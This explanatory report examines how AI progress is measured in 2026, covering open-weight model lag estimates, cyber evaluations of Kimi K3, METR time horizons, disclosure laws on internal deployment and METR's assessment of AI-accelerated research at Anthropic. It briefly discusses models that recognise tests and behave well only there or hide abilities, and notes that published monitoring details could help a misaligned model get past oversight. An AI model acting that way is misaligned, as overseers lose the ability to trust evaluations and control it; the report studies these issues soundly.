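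The choice of tests can explain much more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro looked level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, both about two months old. CAISI committed to its list of nine tests before seeing the results. On six of them, all in mathematics, science or ordinary software engineering, V4 Pro was within five points of Opus 4.6, and it was ahead on four of those six. On the other three it trailed by 14 to 17 points. Two of those three use tasks that aren't public: a set of abstract puzzles, and PortBench, in which models rewrite programs in another programming language.

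Epoch AI made a slightly different comparison, between open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. Most of the best open-weight models in 2026 were Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and some American ones are open-weight, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, and measured how long ago the closed frontier had moved significantly ahead of that level. The average was four months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

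Estimates of how far a model lags behind the frontier depend heavily on the date they count from. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, has 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, has 153.5. Kimi K2.6 is more than eight months behind if the count starts at GPT-5's release, but only five if it starts at Gemini 3 Pro's. CAISI counted from the older model's release when it compared V4 Pro with GPT-5, whereas Epoch AI counts from the day a higher-scoring model came out.

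Epoch AI also uses a lenient standard for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up with a closed one. It resamples the benchmark results many times and counts the open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. If Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag would be six months. Oddly, the 5% rule means that poorer data shorten the estimated lag, because they make it harder to show that the closed model is better.

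A reader can also convert the difference in scores into time. Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months, and the interval runs from six months to just over nine. The same data therefore give a gap of four, six or seven months depending on the rule, so the choice of rule alone can account for three of the four months between Epoch AI's headline figure and CAISI's.

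Secret test questions could explain the rest. Another way to measure the lag is to count the months between a closed model first reaching a certain score on a benchmark, say 60%, and an open-weight model reaching it. OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed several of the same scores on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across about 110 such comparisons on 17 benchmarks, the lag in mid-2026 was roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, which keep their questions secret. Some of this difference could come from how the models are tested. People who run private benchmarks often use outside hosting companies for Chinese models, to keep the questions from the developers, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

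The estimates for cyber capabilities are closer together. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's state testing institute, UK AISI, pairs open-weight models with closed ones that did about as well. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI regards the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, six to seven months behind the closed frontier on a cyber version of the ECI. That doesn't show that the gap had widened since June, because both the tests and the model had changed.

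| Lag | Models behind | Tests | How the lag is counted | Published uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (CAISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five subjects, two with non-public tasks | From the release of an American model of similar ability | None for the lag |
| 4 months (Epoch AI) | Best open-weight model on each day, January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks, combined in the ECI | From the day the closed frontier became significantly better | None in months; 7 to 11 points for the gap in scores |
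| 4 to 6 months (public), 8 to 10 (private) | First open-weight model to reach each score | 17 benchmarks | From the day a closed model first reached the same score | The ranges shown |
| 4 to 7 months (UK AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks and simulated attacks | From the release of a closed model with comparable results | None; the range spans two kinds of test |
| 6 to 7 months (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | Cyber version of the ECI | From when the closed frontier had the same score | The range shown |

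When the frontier is moving fast, an open model can also be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models using an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model scored 60.

Percentage gaps between ratings are harder still to interpret, because the ratings usually have an arbitrary zero. Stanford's AI Index reported in 2026 that the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7% on a leaderboard. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro is 37% below GPT-5.5, but adding 1,000 points to every model's score would reduce the gap to 20% without changing any prediction about which tasks the models can solve.

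For a broad question about mid-2026, a lag of six to eight months fits the evidence better than four, because the four-month figure combines a lenient rule with tests that probably overstate how capable open-weight models are. But all these figures describe past lags, so a bank that wants to know when criminals will be able to download a model as capable as today's best closed one has to forecast how fast open-weight developers will move. UK AISI warns that its results don't predict whether those developers will reproduce the large jumps in cyber capability it saw in April 2026 from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

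### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website that visitors see. In a general ranking of text answers, K3 placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40% less. Both rankings came from Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Axios compared these results with CAISI's estimate of eight months and concluded that America's lead might have collapsed.

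That comparison changed both the model and the test. V4 Pro had been eight months behind on CAISI's tests but only two on DeepSeek's, so a favourable set of tests could already have made the lead look small in the spring. Results for an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, also varied by test. CAISI (2025) found that it beat GPT-5 by 93% to 92% in one mathematics competition but scored 51% against GPT-5's 66% on a test of exploiting software flaws.

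*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model's release. One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. But it never reached the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code the attacker wants, while the strongest models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average. Because the test had only 41 cases, Kimi K3's true rate of reaching that outcome could still be as high as about 7%. In the 32-step simulated network attack, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

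Refusals don't explain the low scores, because Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, and UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the American models' safeguards. A more serious limitation is that they estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. They also tested only cyber ability, so their results don't contradict Arena's.

Arena's rankings were good evidence that Kimi K3 was a strong, cheap choice for building websites, and the cyber results didn't change that. The rankings were only weak evidence that China had caught up in all areas of AI, since a model can top them and still lag at other tasks. After the cyber results, readers should have thought it less likely that China had caught up in all areas than they did before the release.

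Everyone should, however, have raised their estimate of the danger from downloadable models. On the same simulated network, the best open-weight result had advanced from step 11 to step 17 in about a month. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, something only four publicly released closed models had done before. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But one success in ten is weak evidence, because it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders.

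### What can make a score misleading

Test questions often leak into training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's tasks without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to a random quarter of the tasks. It will score 25% plus 60% of the remaining 75%, or 70%. It would score only about 60% on new questions of equal difficulty, which is why testers value private benchmarks. The gap between V4 Pro's public and private results is consistent with leakage but doesn't prove it, because the private benchmarks also test different skills.

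Keeping test questions secret solves only part of the problem. A developer can train a model intensively on tasks that resemble the test without seeing the test, and Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers may do more of this on public benchmarks. Questions also become less secret with use, because an outsider testing a closed model normally has to send them to the developer's servers. If closed models benefit from this exposure, private benchmarks will exaggerate how far open-weight models lag behind.

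Models that can tell a test from real use cause a different problem, which Anthropic admits in its prospectus. Suppose a model does something harmful in 5% of real cases, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see a rate of only 1%. A model that recognises a test could also hide an ability, but it can't solve a problem that is beyond it. Completing a new, hard task is therefore solid evidence of ability, while good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

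Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, feeds back the results and decides when to stop. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, tend to be lower than other testers' scores, probably because of differences in instructions, scaffold and the amount of text the model can process. To rule out a faulty set-up, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on a set of science questions. This was a useful check on the model, but answering science questions hardly tests the scaffold needed for a long hacking task. UK AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models, because the institute made no special effort to get their best performance.

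Giving every model the same token limit can still favour some of them. UK AISI allowed each model 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated network. At advertised prices, that many tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, so comparing the models at equal cost could give quite different results.

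### How long a task can AI complete?

A score of 1,260 means little to most people. METR, the non-profit that studied AI's effect on Anthropic's research, expresses ability as a length of time instead. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, people with the relevant skills do each task first, which gives a typical human time $t$. Each model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

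$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

This is the formula from item response theory again, with the logarithm of human working time as the measure of difficulty. The model's time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI runs, so a model with a five-hour horizon might finish a five-hour task in ten minutes.

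The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two numbers fix the curve, on which each doubling in task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. Extending the curve gives a horizon of about two minutes at 95%. That figure is an extrapolation, but it shows why a company that needs dependable work learns little from the 50% horizon, and why Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected to headlines based on it.

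Fitting the curve requires some tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where the model's ability ran out. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval spans about 15 months of progress, which is too wide to tell whether progress had sped up.

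METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Longer tasks make it harder to measure how long people take. Timing three people on each of 50 week-long tasks would take 6,000 hours of skilled work. Estimating the times would take less work, but if the estimates were double the true times, the measured horizon would be doubled too, an error as large as 3.6 months of progress at the reported rate.

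In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR based its human completion times on a very small and biased sample of people. He also points out that METR's original tasks were unlike real work, because a computer could score them automatically, mistakes had minor consequences and nobody else was involved. METR acknowledged those differences itself. The horizon can still be used to rank models, but the differences make it risky to read "a week" as a week of somebody's job.

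Data from inside companies give some idea of the difference. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we fit METR's curve to each month's two figures, the 50% horizon grew from just under an hour to a little over two hours, while the 80% horizon grew only from about 13 to 17 minutes. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a similar 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, and one of nine minutes for Google. He calculates that extrapolations from benchmarks give 80% horizons 33 to 41 times longer.

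Naam concludes that the benchmark charts badly mislead people about real research. That is fair for anyone who needs reliable results, but the discrepancy is smaller at a 50% success rate. A 40-hour working week is about 17 times OpenAI's figure of just over two hours. Part of that gap arises, as Naam himself mentions, because METR times competent programmers who are new to a task, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. The success rate also varies a lot with the kind of work. OpenAI reports 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

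METR's new tasks also include some that depend on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are a good reason not to assume that progress in coding carries over to choosing what to research. They don't yet show a trend, because it is as hard to fit a curve when models always fail as when they always succeed. A model could get much better at designing tests before it produced one that METR's staff found useful.

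## What do outsiders miss while models are unreleased, and what must developers report?

Most independent tests of a model start when its developer releases it. By then the developer's staff may have used it for months. According to Buck and Anders's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) cites OpenAI's documentation as showing that GPT-4 was available internally for six months before release. Both figures can be right if staff needed a few weeks to make the model usable after pre-training.

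Developers now seem to routinely use models internally before releasing them. Pistillo notes that Anthropic appears to have done this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and OpenAI with GPT-5.5. Anthropic used several versions of Opus 4.6 while it was still training the model.

### Three delays

Outsiders may have to wait to learn that a model exists, to see its test results, or to use it. With GPT-4, rumours aside, these waits all ended on the same day, when OpenAI announced the model, published its results and opened it to customers.

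In November 2023 the press reported on Q*, an OpenAI project that led to o1, the company's first reasoning model. Attentive newspaper readers then knew that something existed, but they had no published results to judge it by until OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Buck and Anders therefore count ten months of secrecy. The work may have started before November, which would make the delay longer. But the early version was presumably weaker than the released one, so OpenAI probably didn't have a model as good as o1 for the whole ten months.

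Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview about a month after it began using the model internally, though it had no plans at the time to release the model. The results showed a large jump in cyber capability. Anyone following only the products on sale would have missed this jump, and even readers of Anthropic's documents would have learned of it about a month late.

| Model | Delay counted from | News that it exists | Test results | Public use |
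|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pre-training | 7 months, for official confirmation | 7 months | 7 months |
| o1 | Press reports about Q* | Immediate, but vague | 10 months | 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Start of internal deployment | At most 1 month | 1 month | No release planned in early 2026 |

These cases don't establish a trend, because the delays are measured from different events. Mythos Preview's delay would be longer if it were also measured from the end of pre-training. People also remember GPT-4 and o1 partly because the wait was long.

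### How much more an insider knows

The estimates in the post come from Buck Shlegeris, the Buck of "Buck and Anders", who heads Redwood Research. He imagines choosing between a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know $n$ months from now and a job at a frontier developer, where he would learn what its staff learn. The insider's advantage is the value of $n$ at which he would find the two equally useful for making AI go well. In the first half of 2026 he put it at 2.5 months.

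The number is Shlegeris's guess about his own case. He asked some company staff, whose median answer was similar, but he wrote that he wasn't very sure of it and would like someone to do a proper survey. $n$ is probably larger for a legislator who relies on published documents. Shlegeris hears industry rumours and talks to company researchers all the time, so he would learn less from a company job than she would.

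The number is low because an employee learns about only one company and has to wait like everyone else for news of the others, and because companies keep some projects secret from their own staff. Shlegeris thinks a technical employee closes more than half of the gap between a researcher like him and the company's chief executive.

Shlegeris considers knowledge of safety practices the most valuable inside information. Outsiders know little about how developers do character training, which shapes a model's personality and values, or how they combine safety training with training for ability. Outsiders also find it hard to judge how managers would react to evidence that a model was misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers didn't intend. Some employees told Shlegeris that inside information had moderately changed their view of the risk of misalignment, while others said their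 view hadn't changed much.

Knowledge of capabilities comes second. His main examples are the long waits before GPT-4 and o1 were released, but he thinks competition now makes companies release models soon after testing them. Insiders can be surprised too. The public's reaction to ChatGPT surprised the people who built it, and DeepSeek-V3 was better than most staff at American companies seem to have expected.

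Shlegeris ranks algorithms last, with a few exceptions. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew how best to divide compute between a larger model and more data before Google DeepMind published its "Chinchilla" results, and knowing this would have helped outsiders predict progress. But he thinks companies generally have few important secrets, because open-weight models with less compute and worse data aren't far behind. This argument is weakened by his own observation that developers of open-weight models probably trained them partly on the output of closed ones, so the developers' algorithms may be further behind than the models' scores are. The ranking also reflects his purpose, and an investor would probably put capabilities and algorithms above safety practice.

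Shlegeris expects insiders' advantage to shrink while competition is close and to grow if one company pulls ahead, for example because its models speed up its own research. A company with a secure lead has less reason to release its best model, so outsiders would learn less from its products about the models it uses internally. Rumours might also stop. Even without a big lead, companies may increasingly sell finished products, such as research assistants, that hide what the underlying model is doing.

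Some evidence from later in 2026 suggests that 2.5 months was too low for at least one subject: how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's September estimate of the speedup was higher than Shlegeris's colleague Ryan Greenblatt had expected. Outsiders also had no measurements of the steep rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research work until September, six months after it began. The comparison between Anthropic's estimate and Greenblatt's is weak evidence, though, because Greenblatt was making a forecast and Anthropic was assessing its own speedup.

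In September, OpenAI held back a model from the public after poor safety results, even though it had close competitors. This complicates the prediction that competition will shorten delays. But newspapers reported the decision that month, so outsiders did learn that the model existed.

### What old information costs

The same delay matters more when progress is faster. If capability doubles every $T$ months and an outsider's information is $d$ months old, the best model is now more capable than she thinks by a factor of

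$$2^{d/T}$$

Suppose capability is measured by METR's time horizon, and she has information about a model that can complete 16-hour tasks. The table compares a doubling time of four months, which is close to recent estimates, with one of two months.

| Age of information | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 1.5 times, or 25 hours | 2.4 times, or 38 hours |
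| 6 months | 2.8 times, or 45 hours | 8 times, or 128 hours |

When the doubling time halves, each factor is squared. To be no further behind than before, she would need information half as old.

She can do better by extrapolating. If she knows the horizon doubles every four months, she can multiply her six-month-old figure by 2.8 and get roughly the right answer. But her estimate will be off if the trend has changed and she hasn't heard about it. If the doubling time fell to two months just after her information was collected, she would estimate 45 hours when the true figure was 128. An insider's main advantage in judging capabilities may therefore be noticing early that progress has sped up or slowed down.

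The 2.5-month delay in the table is only illustrative. Shlegeris's figure covers everything an employee learns, and he thinks staff now get little advance knowledge of capabilities.

### Which models count as internally deployed

A law that requires reports on internal deployment has to define the term. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses a common definition: making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Under this definition, a model no longer counts once customers can use it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, testing models or maintaining the company's core infrastructure, even if the public can use it too.

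The choice of definition affects which cases are included. Charnock and colleagues would include a developer's public model that also writes the training code for its successor, but Kwon and Casper's definition would leave it out. Kwon and Casper would include a model that a developer keeps to itself and uses only to study customers' behaviour, though it probably wouldn't meet Charnock and colleagues' definition.

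The definition based on tasks is more useful for learning how AI contributes to AI development, because public access to a model doesn't reveal what it does inside the company. Staff may also use a version without the usual safeguards, and they can let it change code or start training runs, which customers can't. But a definition based on tasks would miss a dangerous unreleased model that the developer used for something else, so a reporting law would do better to cover both.

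### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, have almost the same rules on internal use. Kwon and Casper explain that both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer has to publish a transparency report only when it releases a model. For internal use, large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Every three months, they must also send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of these risks.

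EU law is less clear. The AI Act applies to companies that put an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it for their own use. But its rules for general-purpose models refer only to placing a model on the market. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model should count as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A coding agent with access to the company's servers would be such a system. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act covers most models in serious internal use, and that its exemption for scientific research doesn't extend to work on commercial models. Pistillo calls the matter an open question, which is the safer view because recitals guide how courts read a law but aren't binding by themselves.

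Even if the Act covers internal deployment, European regulators may not learn much about a particular unreleased model. The Code of Practice, which sets out how developers that sign it can comply with the Act, requires a detailed report when a model goes on the market. Before that, regulators mainly get a high-level description of the developer's safety process and reports of serious incidents.

| Law | Does internal deployment trigger a duty? | Who gets the reports? | What does the public see? |
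|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Yes, for large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services: quarterly summaries, and serious incidents within 15 days | The developer's framework; a transparency report when it releases a model |
| RAISE Act, New York | Yes, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services: quarterly summaries, and serious incidents within 72 hours | As in California |
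| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, but untested | EU AI Office: safety framework and serious incidents; a model report at market entry | A summary of training data once the model is on the market |

Illinois lawmakers also passed a frontier-model safety bill, SB 315, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* mentions as background to a federal proposal. How much the Illinois bill helps outsiders depends on the three questions in the table, starting with whether it defines deployment to include internal use.

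The state laws require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively." A model can go from experiments to daily work without anyone deciding to deploy it. The developer also decides which changes to a model are big enough to disclose. Kwon and Casper give the example of a developer that assesses a model in January and then modifies it every day through February. By March the model could be much more capable, even though the developer might have classed each change as too small to report.

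Quarterly reports limit this problem but don't remove it. Just before a new report arrives, the last one is three months old. If capability doubles every four months, the best model could by then be 1.7 times as capable as when the developer wrote the report, or 2.8 times if it doubles every two months.

Regulators also have trouble knowing whom to ask. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators need information about a developer to establish that the law covers it, but often can't demand that information until they have established coverage. New York's law helps by requiring large developers to register. The problem is smaller for the biggest companies, because physical evidence already shows that training GPT-6 Astra took well over 10²⁶ operations, a common legal threshold. But registrations and satellite images don't show which models a company is running internally.

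The main weakness is that regulators receive summaries without the underlying test data, and neither state law gives them an independent way to check what they are told. California does protect employees who report serious risks. The public doesn't receive the quarterly summaries, so the laws shorten the delay more for officials than for everyone else.

### Bills in Congress

No US federal law requires such reports. The White House accord that AI executives signed in September is voluntary (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), but Congress had passed none of them.

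The FRONTIER Act has been through the most drafts. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes a published framework that covers decisions about internal use, an annual independent audit and a public, redacted version of the audit report. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as pending in a House committee.

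Trahan has since been rewriting it. The original would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. The version she outlined on 19 November would keep stricter state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the rewrite also adds disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes.

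The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would do more about unreleased models by having government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before internal as well as external deployment. The explicit mention of internal deployment matters. Kwon and Casper found that an earlier Senate proposal's ban on unapproved deployment applied only once a model left the developer's custody. But most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage. If capability doubled every four months until then, models would be about 23 times as capable as when Congress passed the act.

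Bills that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. AP reports that President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. Outsiders therefore can't count on federal reports about internal deployment in 2027.

### What developers could disclose

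Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use of models changes significantly. The reports would cover what the models can do, what companies use them for, what safeguards apply and who is in charge of them. The public would get a high-level version, and regulators or trusted assessors would get the details.

Some of the questions would be hard to answer vaguely, such as what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how, or whether models typically work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days. Charnock and colleagues would give priority to the question about human review, along with how internal models differ in ability from public ones, what safeguards the internal models have, and which worrying behaviours the company looks for and how it would respond. Americans for Responsible Innovation,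 an advocacy group, also wants firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

Developers reasonably object that publishing how they divide their compute could reveal a new training run to competitors well before release. If the figures showed a sudden shift towards internal research, competitors might rush to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only rough or delayed figures and giving precise ones to regulators. That would protect the company but leave the public with older information, which is a bigger problem the faster AI advances.

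Describing a company's monitoring system publicly could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get past it. Charnock and colleagues therefore separate safeguards that catch bad behaviour from training methods that shape how a model behaves. Publishing the training methods would rarely expose a specific weakness. Shlegeris thinks outsiders would gain most from knowing about safety practice, including these methods, so companies could disclose some of the most valuable information at fairly low security risk, though they may still want to keep the methods from competitors.

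Disclosure could also make companies less willing to look for problems, since they would have to publish what they found. Confidential reviews reduce that risk, but again the public doesn't see the findings.

A developer could also understate the risks. Charnock and colleagues think it would have little incentive to, because its reports create a written record that people could later hold against it. This argument is persuasive only if someone eventually finds out the truth, and internal use leaves few traces outside the company. Charnock and colleagues accept that reports are hard to verify without access to the models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR such access for a risk assessment in 2026.

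## What changes when independent assessors are let inside?

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development. METR published their conclusions on 5 November. Outsiders had argued about the size of this speedup all year with little evidence except public benchmarks, company blog posts and system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models.

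METR got most of the data it asked for. Mowshowitz lists test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, the history of improvements in training methods, headcount, counts of code changes, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on topics agreed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration collected data for METR, ran analyses and commented on its work. METR would have struggled to make sense of the data without them, but it probably also relied on them to learn which data existed.

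### How much faster, and why

METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a goal clear enough for a computer or a language model to grade the result. The best published evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. On this index, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

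This is fairly strong evidence that something changed, since even the bottom of the interval is well above 1, but weaker evidence of how much. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, partly because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace is 20% faster than the pace in those years, Anthropic is now moving at about 1.6 times normal. METR also said the speedup might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define, according to an AP story on NewsBreak. But some growth rates were still rising near the end of the assessment, which would make an average over the whole year too low.

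The cause of the acceleration is harder to work out. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's best guess is that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though METR calls this number very uncertain. Other possible causes include more staff, more compute for experiments, and good ideas that people had without AI's help. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025.

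If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's added help would have been about 1.18, so AI would be making Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because Anthropic's staff already used AI before October 2025 and the starting pace includes that help.

METR also collected staff's estimates of their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Mythos 5. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought, and because a more productive employee doesn't make the whole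 company faster by the same factor.

A rough calculation shows how little the polls can settle. Suppose the pace of progress depends on staff productivity in this way:

$$\text{speedup in progress} = g^{a}$$

where $g$ is the gain in productivity and $a$ describes how much progress depends on people's work. Redwood Research's estimate that a fivefold gain would double the pace implies that $a$ is about 0.43, so a twelvefold gain would speed up progress 2.9 times. Anthropic said in the spring that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the fourfold gain it had measured. That implies that $a$ is about 0.19, and a twelvefold gain would speed up progress only 1.6 times. If staff exaggerate threefold and the true gain is four, the two answers fall to 1.8 and 1.3. The polls are therefore compatible with nearly everything from 1.3 to 3, which is the range METR started with.

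METR had made similar criticisms in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). That report cited a staff survey too, which METR thought provided little evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR's earlier research had also found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

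### What people believed before November

According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration. They argued, reasonably, that each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last and that progress had depended heavily on growing compute, so doubling the pace without faster growth in compute would take a remarkable increase in something else.

One of them, the METR researcher Kwa (2026), had argued in July that such an increase was under way. He started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before, he applied several standard economic models and found that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed. Even if the result was right, progress need not have doubled. By the formula above, a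 twofold gain in productivity speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.35, close to the 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected for the year.

Anthropic's own estimates came closer to METR's. In its August risk report, the company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, and a later card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7 times.

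The August statement doesn't clearly contradict METR's numbers, since AI could be making research 1.6 times as fast while other changes bring the total to 1.9. But METR also read a private version of the August report, which outsiders couldn't compare with the public one. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

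Public test results were hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April, but traced it to reasoning models. OpenAI had released one such model, o1, in 2024, before most of the talk about AI speeding up AI research. An outsider could therefore accept that progress had accelerated and still doubt that Anthropic was doing anything new.

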